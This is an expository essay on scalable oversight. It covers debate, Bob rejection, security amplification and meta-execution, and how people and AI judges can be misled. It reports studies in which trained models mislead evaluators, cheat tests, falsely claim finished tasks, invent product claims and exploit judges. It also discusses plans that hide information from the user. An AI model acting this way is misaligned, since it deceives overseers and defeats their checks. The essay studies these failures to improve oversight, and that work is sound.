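Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, took up this problem at the UK AI Security Institute in a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post treats the human judge as a function *H*, which takes a question and returns an answer that may vary from one occasion to the next. It would be a lot to ask that a tree of questions give safe answers whatever mistakes *H* makes. Irving therefore looks for a weaker assumption about people that might be enough:

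*H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from *μ*.

The distribution *μ* describes how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions *H* gets wrong. Irving hopes other methods can deal with known weak spots.

The assumption has little meaning until *μ* is specified, and Irving considers two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that reach judges at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. In the example above, judges are wrong on 1% of the natural distribution and 90% of the induced one. A low error rate on natural questions does not make a debate safe, because trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions, almost all of them from the small fraction people get wrong.

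Researchers can observe the induced distribution of questions by watching the trained debaters, though they may not know the natural distribution. They can't determine how often the judges answer correctly just by seeing which questions come up.

### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

Irving proposes a rule called Bob rejection. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate puts one of them to the judge, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The set must be small:

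P(a question drawn from *μ* is in Bob's set) ≤ *ε*

Suppose Alice defends a false claim, and her case depends on a leaf that the judge gets wrong. If people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, Bob's allowance covers all their mistakes, so he can correct the one that matters if he can find it. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to overwrite correct answers and defeat a true claim. Irving concludes that, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an *ε*-fraction of errors, meaning that its conclusion still follows whichever answers Bob overwrites.

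An argument that depends on a single leaf fails this test. If the case for the bus line rests on the survey table's 6,000 trips a day, Bob overwrites that answer and wins. Alice could add ticket sales from a similar route and a count of people at bus stops, but this helps only if Bob can't overwrite all three. He may well be able to, because his allowance is a share of all the questions in *μ*. If *μ* covers a million equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers, enough to cover every leaf of a 1,000-leaf tree.

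A robust argument must therefore draw on questions spread so widely across *μ* that overwriting 1% of them can't change the conclusion. As with ordinary errors, an average of yes-or-no answers to questions drawn at random from *μ* holds up well, but a proof that needs every step to be correct does badly unless Alice has other proofs that use different steps.

Bob's set would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests taking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters learn the main question but before they start arguing. Cliff says whether Bob may overwrite each answer, and is reset after every query so that earlier queries can't influence later ones. We can check whether Cliff says yes too often by asking him about random questions from *μ*. If he says no to 300 in a row, we can be about 95% confident that he would say yes to less than 1% of questions drawn from *μ*.

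However, Cliff would need to work out much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving does not know how to build the set gradually as the debate proceeds, and it is less clear what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Can anyone measure the bound?

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose *ε*. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check. But many of the questions we would want to ask human judges have no known true answers to compare theirs with.

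Irving offered two replies. First, in some cases, researchers could get more accurate answers by giving larger, more expert teams more time, then use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This requires knowing *μ*, which Irving admits is hard, and it would miss any mistakes the experts also make. Second, researchers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving says this "isn't amazing", but expects to need the same approach for many safety settings. We would learn how many mistakes a system can guard against while remaining useful, but not whether people make more than that.

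Dai also asked which kinds of question have arguments this robust, and gave an analogy that suggests there may be few. In it, the human judge is replaced by an infallible device that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice says that a program stops, but she can't prove it without the device. The questions relevant to her program are a tiny fraction of questions about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice then loses, even though her claim is true and the device never makes a mistake.

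Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, which he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply covered only how to set *ε*, and the post gives no example of a hard question with a robust argument. The rule may therefore protect against false claims but also reject most of the true claims that make debate worth having.

### What happened when people were the target

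*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes mistakes harder for people to catch. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness.

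To see whether the mistakes had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked at tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers about passages before training and 65% after, or 47% and 70% with a second reward model. For programs, approval of wrong answers rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

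Later work casts doubt on how far this finding applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the passages very short. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

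Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and room for the model to reason. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that the missing passages are realistic because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

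The dispute helps show when training a model on approval is dangerous. A model can usually win approval by giving the right answer, but if it can't find that answer, it can win more approval only by making wrong answers more convincing. Something similar may happen when AI systems face impossible coding tasks. According to figures cited in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished them in 29% of attempts. These figures alone don't show that training on approval caused the behaviour.

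Yet a model may also mislead people even when it has the correct information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that it did in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. When its information said that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. Tests of what the model treated as true suggested that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but its statements depended on them less.

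Rewarding persuasion directly has a similar but smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss politics with AI across several experiments. In one, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind, and the system sent the top-scoring one. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of packing in more claims.

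Training can strengthen this side effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models learned to change a simulated listener's beliefs. When the listener was stubborn, the number of claims they invented rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

### What happened when AI models were the judges

Researchers can follow the process more closely with AI judges, because they can compare thousands of verdicts with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, in a format that left it no room to reason. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of all answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. Among wrong answers, the share it approved rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families.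 A panel of three that had to approve unanimously accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before training.

Zhou also shows how far approval can exceed accuracy. If a share *a* of answers is correct, and the judge has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then

approval rate − *a* = (1 − *a*)*m* − *af* ≤ 1 − *a*

At 20% accuracy, approval can exceed accuracy by up to 80 points. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was 9 after training. Approval therefore can't exceed accuracy by as much when the model is capable, at least on tasks it can do.

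Stricter judges reward fewer wrong answers, but they can also lead models to withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), training with AI judges taught models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, because the judges had rewarded those answers. A stricter threshold cut this to about one, but on new questions the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers per 100 that they knew.

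Debate offers another defence, because an opponent gains by exposing mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge and basing rewards on its verdicts. Without an opponent, the solver soon won more approval while becoming less accurate, even though each reward was the average of eight verdicts. When a critic was also trained to argue against each solution, the judge could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer during training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers.

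The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic too little space to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them in some similar way.

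### Would small steps be harder to exploit?

None of these studies broke the judging into steps. The evaluators and AI judges assessed whole answers, and the persuasion experiments measured changes in belief. The results show that training can find and exploit judges' mistakes, but they don't show how many it would find if people judged one step at a time.

A single step gives an AI less room to make a wrong answer convincing. It may also be small enough for the judge to work out before seeing the AI's answer. In Zhou's experiments, a judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. Answering first helps only where people can answer the step reliably on their own, and it doesn't protect against a badly chosen question.

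Ought's film-review experiment is the closest thing to a test of this with people, because its experts also built cases for false claims. But those experts were people who built small trees and weren't trained on which quotes had fooled earlier judges, as an AI trained on the judges' verdicts would be.

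## Do short inputs protect judges from manipulation?

Assumption 4 is that small steps prevent manipulation. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to keep their statements short for this reason, and Christiano took the idea much further in 2016. If only fairly complex messages can corrupt a person, and nobody in the tree ever has to read anything that complex, then even a very clever AI could not corrupt them.

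He called this proposal security amplification. Unlike reliability amplification, it is meant to protect a group against messages that would corrupt any of its members.

Christiano uses "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating honestly with the rest of the group, such as a threat, a trick or a misleading philosophical argument. An attack is worse than an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a table, because a corrupted judge may try to sabotage the work instead of helping. An AI trained to imitate people would inherit their vulnerability to attacks.

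### Splitting questions below the danger level

The argument needs some measure of how complex a question is. Let *k*<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*<sub>0</sub> the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. Christiano hopes that

*k*<sub>0</sub> < *k*<sub>A</sub>

If so, the group can split any question of complexity *k*<sub>A</sub> or more until every piece is below *k*<sub>A</sub>, so no piece can contain an attack. An attacker then needs a more complex input to corrupt the group than to corrupt one person. Developers can train an AI to imitate the group, build a new group from copies of that AI, and repeat. After enough rounds, the simplest attack might be too complex for anyone to find.

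Complexity here means roughly how long you would have to wait for a question to come up by chance. Christiano imagines picking a question at random by any method that isn't malicious, such as typing random characters or thinking of an event in his life. Half the time, he would think of a question and then pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If *μ*(*Q*) is the chance of ending up with question *Q*, its complexity is

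*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

A familiar question can therefore be simpler than a shorter string of gibberish.

On this measure, a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if it could have come from many others. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could help to answer "Did [a] cause the Great Depression?" or "Did the Spanish flu cause [a]?" If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler if someone who sees only that subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its source. The multiplication in the bus example should pass this test easily, because it could appear in many different reports. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity, and expected to find a better one.

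### How short is short enough?

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random questions would not include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe assuming this for 10<sup>30</sup> questions, and did not know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

These are guesses, but people could test the lower one. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million in a working year. Christiano expected people trying to write attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. A year's work would then equal testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. Even at the higher rate, the same ten people would need about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years to test the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> random questions.

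William Saunders, an AI researcher who wrote an explanation of Christiano's approach, worked out how large an input could be if it had to come from a set of either size.

| Type of input | 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
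| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English text can be longer because much of it is predictable.

Judges in the experiments on decomposition and debate have read far more than ten words at a time. A single rebuttal quote in Ought's film-review trees could be about 35 words long, which is close to the size that Christiano considers unsafe, and the judge read other text as well. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training wrote up to 150 words. We therefore can't learn from either experiment how safe judges would be with ten-word inputs.

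### Handling text that nobody reads

If each member of a group sees only ten words, the group needs some way to answer questions about a 200-page report. Christiano's method, meta-execution, uses pointers, which are labels that stand for material stored elsewhere. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to give to the first person directly. With pointers, that person can read "sort [list]" and pass the label on.

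Each person can open a pointer, create a new helper, send a helper a message or give an answer. In the bus example, one person might see only "Does [report] support [claim]?" and ask a helper what kind of claim [claim] is. A few people read small pieces of the original text, but everyone else sees only what others in the group have written. An attacker who controls the text would have to reach everyone else through people who are trying not to write anything harmful. Christiano tested this idea on three imaginary weaknesses.

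Suppose a person has an unknown weakness and fails when they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". With meta-execution, the phrase arrives as a list of three pointers, and a different helper reads each word. The group can then work out what the phrase means without any member seeing all of it. Someone might still write the phrase by accident while discussing its meaning, so members vary their wording at random to make it hard for an attacker to force any particular phrase. This works only if the phrase is unusual, because people would soon write a common phrase like "one more" anyway.

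Splitting up the words of an argument does not help if the argument is more convincing than it deserves to be, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. Christiano suggests evaluating it abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and having helpers examine the contents. The group then reviews the steps, asks whether it should have been persuaded, and splits any misleading step further. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces people and still looks sound when they review their reasoning, and at every further level of review. More rounds of security amplification would not make such an argument any harder to find.

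Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived all this scrutiny should be called unreasonably convincing. This reply seems to overestimate human reviewers. Someone who thinks a coin is due to land heads after five tails will accept an argument that relies on this belief, and will probably approve of the reasoning when they review it.

The third weakness is an intuition that people can't explain or break down further. For example, a thought experiment about torture might upset someone so much that they give an irrational answer. The group could vary the details of the question, look for reasons why the intuition might be unreliable, and treat the answer as only one piece of evidence. Varying the details helps if one wording causes the faulty reaction, but much less if every version does.

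Christiano experimented with meta-execution for part of a summer and became more optimistic about it. He pointed out that researchers could test it cheaply, with people playing every role.

### A judge who could be a lookup table

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read whatever fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only very short inputs from a limited set, and this limit covers both the question and helpers' answers. High-bandwidth overseers are easier to imagine and could start work today, but one corrupted by an attack could pass it on to the others. Christiano therefore thought low-bandwidth overseers were more likely to be secure.

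If the set of permitted inputs is small enough, developers can record a person's answer to each one in a lookup table and use the table instead of the person. A low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only short inputs, can therefore do only what such a table could do. Answering 10<sup>8</sup> questions at 30 seconds each would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a large company could pay for. Several people could then check the entries and correct any mistakes they find before the table is used.

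The table would contain very little of what makes a person a good judge. Saunders argues that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason with such small pieces, and the AI would then learn that reasoning. This moves much of the trust from the judges to whoever designs the procedure. The system would also lose abilities that depend on seeing something whole, such as translating a sentence. Christiano accepts this, but thinks the system could consult human translators if it learned to use their answers safely. He was more hopeful about recognising pictures. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed and the judge could look at only one pixel, and he believed an honest debater could win it quite easily.

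Short inputs do not protect against ordinary mistakes either. If people answer 1% of the 10<sup>8</sup> questions wrongly, the table has a million wrong entries, which an AI could exploit without corrupting anyone.

### Can a group be corrupt when its members are not?

One entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach argued that an attack might not need to corrupt any individual. People who follow pointers and exchange messages can together carry out any computation, given enough steps. An input could therefore work like a computer program, with each member performing one harmless step and the whole group producing whatever the attacker wanted. Saunders suggested that we might have to accept this possibility and hope such inputs are hard to find or rarely work. But he added that short inputs, though they protect each member, could make the group less secure, because people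 who see very little may be less able to notice this kind of attack.

Christiano had raised a similar problem himself. One member of the group might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action best satisfies that description. Both questions are sensible, but together they make the group pursue a rough description of the user's values, which could lead to actions the user would hate. According to Christiano, good sense isn't enough to avoid this. People also need to understand which ways of pursuing a goal are dangerous, and researchers do not yet understand this well. This is a serious difficulty for the reply to the critics, because small steps were supposed to make such expertise unnecessary.

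Christiano also claimed less for security amplification than assumption 4 requires. It would remove weaknesses that an AI inherits from people, but not those that training introduces. It also would not, by itself, protect overseers from the AI they are training, which is the case that matters most when an AI learns to exploit its judges. In a later note, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own.

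### Why have so few people worked on it?

A reader of the forum where Christiano's proposal appeared asked why people rarely mentioned security amplification or meta-execution any more, after a search found only one passing reference in three years. Someone replied that these methods sounded like building a bureaucracy from well-behaved members, and that such a bureaucracy might not behave well.

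Meta-execution is also hard to understand. In *What does meta-execution without indirection look like*, someone trying to learn about iterated amplification in depth calls it "especially confusing". Ought might have tested the method, but turned to other work.

Other researchers worried more about weaknesses in AI systems than in people. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most safety plans rely on helper AI systems, which the main system could exploit. It rates this risk as high for debate and similar methods. If the helpers are that easy to exploit, protecting the human judge may seem less urgent.

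The problem may also be too hard to solve soon. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. He thinks this could take decades. Nobody seems to have measured how complex the simplest attack on a person is, so the proposal's central hope remains untested.

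### Do brief glimpses mislead people?

Some experiments have tested whether subtle changes to a picture can mislead people who see it only briefly. They limited how long people saw each picture, not how much it contained, which was far more than 24 pixels. They are still useful because an overseer who judges thousands of small steps may spend very little time on each.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the pictures to make computer vision models answer incorrectly. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that people weren't just reacting to worse picture quality,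 the researchers also tested pictures with the same alterations applied upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse on the altered pictures than on these controls. People with unlimited time generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated that the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the controls. The estimate seems to come from the same 38 people, so it is not independent confirmation. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Extra time may therefore help less than the 2018 results suggested, although the alterations may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

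In three more experiments, almost 400 people each time looked at two slightly different versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. They had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed something else. They chose the version that computer models would choose 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. An effect this small matters mainly when a judge has little other evidence.

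*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision* tested several kinds of misleading image and found that people agreed only weakly with the computer models. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for their choice of images and answer options. Many of these images were very different from the subtly altered photographs, so the results don't directly contradict the finding that people and machines make the same mistakes on those photographs.

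A ten-word question has almost no room for changes too small to notice, whereas a photograph has room for thousands. A judge can also read the question several times in 30 seconds. If the alterations to photographs worked because they were spread over many pixels, the very short text used in decomposition should be safer.

### Do shorter messages persuade less?

For text, the best evidence comes from conversations about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI's replies averaged 294 words. Talking to the AI moved people's ratings about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did.

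The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply, a cut of four-fifths, and slowed it to human writing speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about 70% of the original, which was still as much as elite debaters achieved after hours of coaching (9.7 points). The delay, rather than the shorter replies, may have caused some of that loss.

The number of factual claims may matter more than the number of words. The length limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to persuade people too.

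This is encouraging for decomposition, because a leaf should contain only one claim. But before coaching, the elite debaters still moved people 8.3 points while making only about three checkable claims per conversation. Even the shortened AI conversations contained about 350 words from the AI, roughly ten times Saunders's upper figure, so they don't show how persuasive a single sentence can be.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later. That fading would not help an overseer much, because training uses the verdict the overseer gives at the time.

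Other research has tested messages closer to the size of a leaf. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) gave people recommendations with explanations of about 30 words. Small differences in length did not predict whether people chose the more sustainable option, but the way the explanation presented that option did. Presentation was estimated to multiply the odds of choosing it by more than 1.84, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Thirty words is at the upper end of Saunders's range, so a message of that length can influence a choice. But these choices were matters of preference, and people may be harder to sway when they are checking a sum.

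*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also suggests that a message's length is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Word count partly explained the AI's advantage when the researchers analyzed it alone, but not when they also included other features of the messages.

In iterated amplification, AI systems answer most of the subquestions, so what persuades them matters too. *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025) found that AI systems generally found longer messages from other AI systems more persuasive, especially on questions with objective answers. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words* (2026) retested models on image questions they had already answered correctly. Adding long neutral paragraphs left their accuracy close to 100%, but adding one persuasive paragraph of similar length lowered it much more. Limiting AI judges to short messages may make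 them harder to mislead, but the limit would have to be well below a paragraph.

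## Who decides how a task is split and how the answers are combined?

Assumption 5 is that splitting a task and recombining the answers require no further trust. Christiano considers a pair of questions, one about what the user wants and the other about what behaviour is best according to that description. Here the split itself does the harm, because the two questions together create an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some target.

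Suppose the user is the town council, and one person in the group reports that it wants as many bus trips as possible, which is a fair summary of its transport policy. Someone else looks for the plan that scores highest by this description and finds that it is to cut the route into three. Every passenger then has to change twice, so 2,000 journeys count as 6,000 trips. Both people answered their questions correctly, but the council would hate the resulting bus service.

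Christiano discussed the example in comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 post by Dai about whether an AI can learn to be helpful and keep its user in control. He thought that asking for the best behaviour would stay unsafe even with a very good description of the user and a mild search. The question assumes the description is right, so the best plan never includes checking it with the council. If the council would cancel the plan on hearing about it, the best plan might even include keeping quiet.

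Christiano would ask instead what to do given that the description is only a best guess about what the user values. That wording gives the group a reason to find out more. If the task were to make the user some toast, he would ask for the fastest way that keeps the user in control, or for the pros and cons along with the method, rather than just for the fastest way. If a plan came to include making sure that the user can't interfere, whoever was working on it should notice that the step is bad.

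These differences are easy to miss. Dai and Saunders had both studied Christiano's approach closely, and the example confused them both. Dai had assumed that the description would include its own uncertainty, and guessed that over 80% of readers had also been confused. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to keep the user in control. Whoever writes the questions needs to know this, even if the person who multiplies 6,000 by 250 doesn't. Christiano expected to have to advise people about this before they started.

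### Can good people add up to a bad group?

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, wrote a long criticism of Christiano's approach, to which Christiano replied point by point. The part that concerns decomposition has four premises:

1. Good parts do not guarantee a good whole. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. He thinks that the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person in it doesn't. If a lack of understanding in the parts need not carry over to the whole, good intentions need not either.
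2. People's good intentions guide only what they understand. If the room is ordering dinner in Chinese, the person inside can't make the order reflect their own taste in food.
3. In a large tree, nobody understands the whole. Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with no idea of the overall picture.
4. To be useful, the group must produce ideas that its members don't understand. Yudkowsky's example is Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes a real grasp of calculus. He imagines members who start the day knowing only arithmetic and get as far as algebra by the end of it.

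Yudkowsky concludes that having good members does not make the group's result good. Letting members break the rules when something seems wrong would not help, because they can't tell whether a technique they don't understand is being used for a good purpose. He also expects that a group much smarter than its members and trained to win their approval would learn to manipulate them.

Christiano agreed with the first premise. In the comments on Dai's post, he wrote that a giant organisation of aligned agents, meaning agents that are trying to do what their users want, can be unaligned, and so can a long computation that one well-meaning person carries out by hand. But he thought that bad aims come from particular optimisation pressures, such as the search for the plan that scores highest on a fixed description. His plan was to start with weak agents that are not running any such search, combine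 them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one, and repeat.

This supplies the extra assumption that Yudkowsky said was missing, but it leaves his point about understanding largely unanswered. Somebody has to recognise a dangerous search spread over many messages, and in the bus example neither question on its own reveals the search. Christiano acknowledged that it is "tricky" to combine agents without starting a new search of this kind, and he could see why someone might think this step contains the whole problem.

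He also named a danger that better questions alone would not remove. People in a large group pass on some messages and drop others, which favours messages that spread easily. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, later gave an example in which someone deep in the tree ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know some fact, with an argument to back it up. If the message is catchy enough, people at each level will pass it up, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the catchiest will reach the top. Christiano thought that applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals could probably deal with this, but he lacked the tools to analyse it.

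### Has anyone tested this?

Christiano thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided up, and he proposed that he and Yudkowsky settle it by trying simple, concrete tasks on which they expected different results. Inventing Hessian-free optimization was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so they needed other tasks, and Christiano wasn't sure which ones Yudkowsky would consider hard enough. Ought's experiments tested part of the dispute by measuring whether groups reached correct answers, but a group can fail to do so without pursuing anything its members would object to.

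More recent experiments with AI agents do compare the aims of groups and individuals. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied teams of AI models that had each received alignment training. A conference version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, describes 12 tasks, some for an AI consultancy that solves business problems and some for an AI software team. In both settings, the teams' solutions served the business goal better than a single model's did but were less aligned.

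This supports Yudkowsky's first premise, which Christiano had already granted. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's remedy, because the teams were not designed to avoid dangerous searches, and their members had jobs in a company, which is very different from answering one small question.

The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* hints that a shared view may help keep a group on course. It describes attempts to build simulated companies of AI agents in which the company as a whole would drift into bad practice. Several attempts failed to produce this drift because every agent could read the same memo, and the company then behaved like a group editing a single note. The evidence is anecdotal, but it raises a concern about decomposition, because local judgments remove that shared view.

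### A person, an AI or a fixed procedure

A tree needs many good splits as well as many good leaf judgments. If each split divides a question in two, a tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 splits. Suppose people judge all the leaves perfectly, but each split has a 1% chance of leaving out something that matters, as the bus tree left out free passes. If any such omission spoils the answer, the chance that the root is right is 0.99<sup>999</sup>, or about 0.004%. Splitting each question ten ways cuts the number of splits to 111 and raises the chance to 33%, provided that the larger splits are no more likely to leave something out. How much trust this requires depends on who or what makes the splits.

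A fixed procedure needs the least trust while the work is going on. In the prime-counting game, Alice always cuts the range in half, so the two parts cover every number exactly once. Anyone can check this rule before the game begins and then rely on it for every split. Similarly, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for their million-step puzzle. We still have to trust whoever designed the procedure and whoever decided that it suits the task.

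But nobody has a rule like this for finding out what a council wants. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai raised a related problem. Saunders had suggested that AI researchers could train overseers to spot ambiguities even though each overseer sees only very short inputs. Dai replied that overseers trained so thoroughly would just be carrying out an algorithm by hand, and asked why not run it on a computer instead.

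Christiano gave two reasons why the method might still be useful. First, an algorithm might work but be far too slow, and training an AI to reproduce its results could make it practical. Second, even people limited to small inputs can express much more than a hand-written program can. He estimated that if the method worked at all, there was about a 50% chance it would rest on an explicit procedure, in which case human overseers might be unnecessary.

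A person can adapt the split to the task, and might think to ask how many passengers hold free passes. But they must know about buses, recognise unsafe pairs of questions and see enough of the problem to notice what is missing. When people built Ought's trees, even those who knew their material well made mistakes that caused true claims to fail. Seeing enough of the problem also conflicts with keeping inputs short, which is meant to protect people from manipulation. Someone who sees only "Does [report] support [claim]?" has no reason to think of free passes. Dai argued that if the group also divides up the work of splitting tasks, it may lose much of what people know about how to split them helpfully.

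In process supervision and iterated amplification, an AI often splits the task. A model that has learned to imitate how a person splits tasks will copy that person's omissions and add its own errors. Training an AI on approval adds another problem, because it rewards any split that leads to approved steps. A bus tree with no question about free passes would do well, since every step in it is true. Judges can't correct this by examining the questions they receive more carefully.

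Here we have to trust either the training or some check on the splits. One possible check is to ask separately, at each split, whether the answers would settle the question above if they were all correct. Ought's judges were asked a similar question at the root of each tree, and they missed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China. Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out omissions. We then don't need to trust whoever proposed the split, as long as the opponent can find the omission and explain it to the judge. But in some splits, the opponent can't find the flaw either.

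### Subtasks that still need an expert

Combining the answers can require as much judgment as splitting the question. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving examine this in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), which concerns plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. At the end of such a project, somebody must estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Releasing the system to find out would be unsafe, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence.

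One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a small test model is to whether the next system is scheming. The question is short, but answering it well takes an expert, and experts may disagree. If they overrate the experiment's relevance, every safety assessment that relies on it could be wrong. So some branches of the tree may end in a question that is still hard, which is also a problem for assumption 1.

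Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful as long as people can judge each subtask more easily than the whole. This is a more modest claim than the original reply to the critics, which was that decomposition would produce steps anyone could get right. It may also need a further condition, that the subtasks are easier by enough to make up for their number or that the method needs fewer verdicts, as debate does. Suppose an expert judges the whole question correctly 70% of the time, and decomposition produces ten subtasks that experts judge with 95% accuracy. If the answer depends on all ten and the errors are independent, it will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

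### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even perfect answers to the subtasks can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine AI agents producing ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as ten separate pieces of evidence would find them very reassuring, but all ten could be misleading if they all depend on the same theory of AI behaviour and that theory is wrong.

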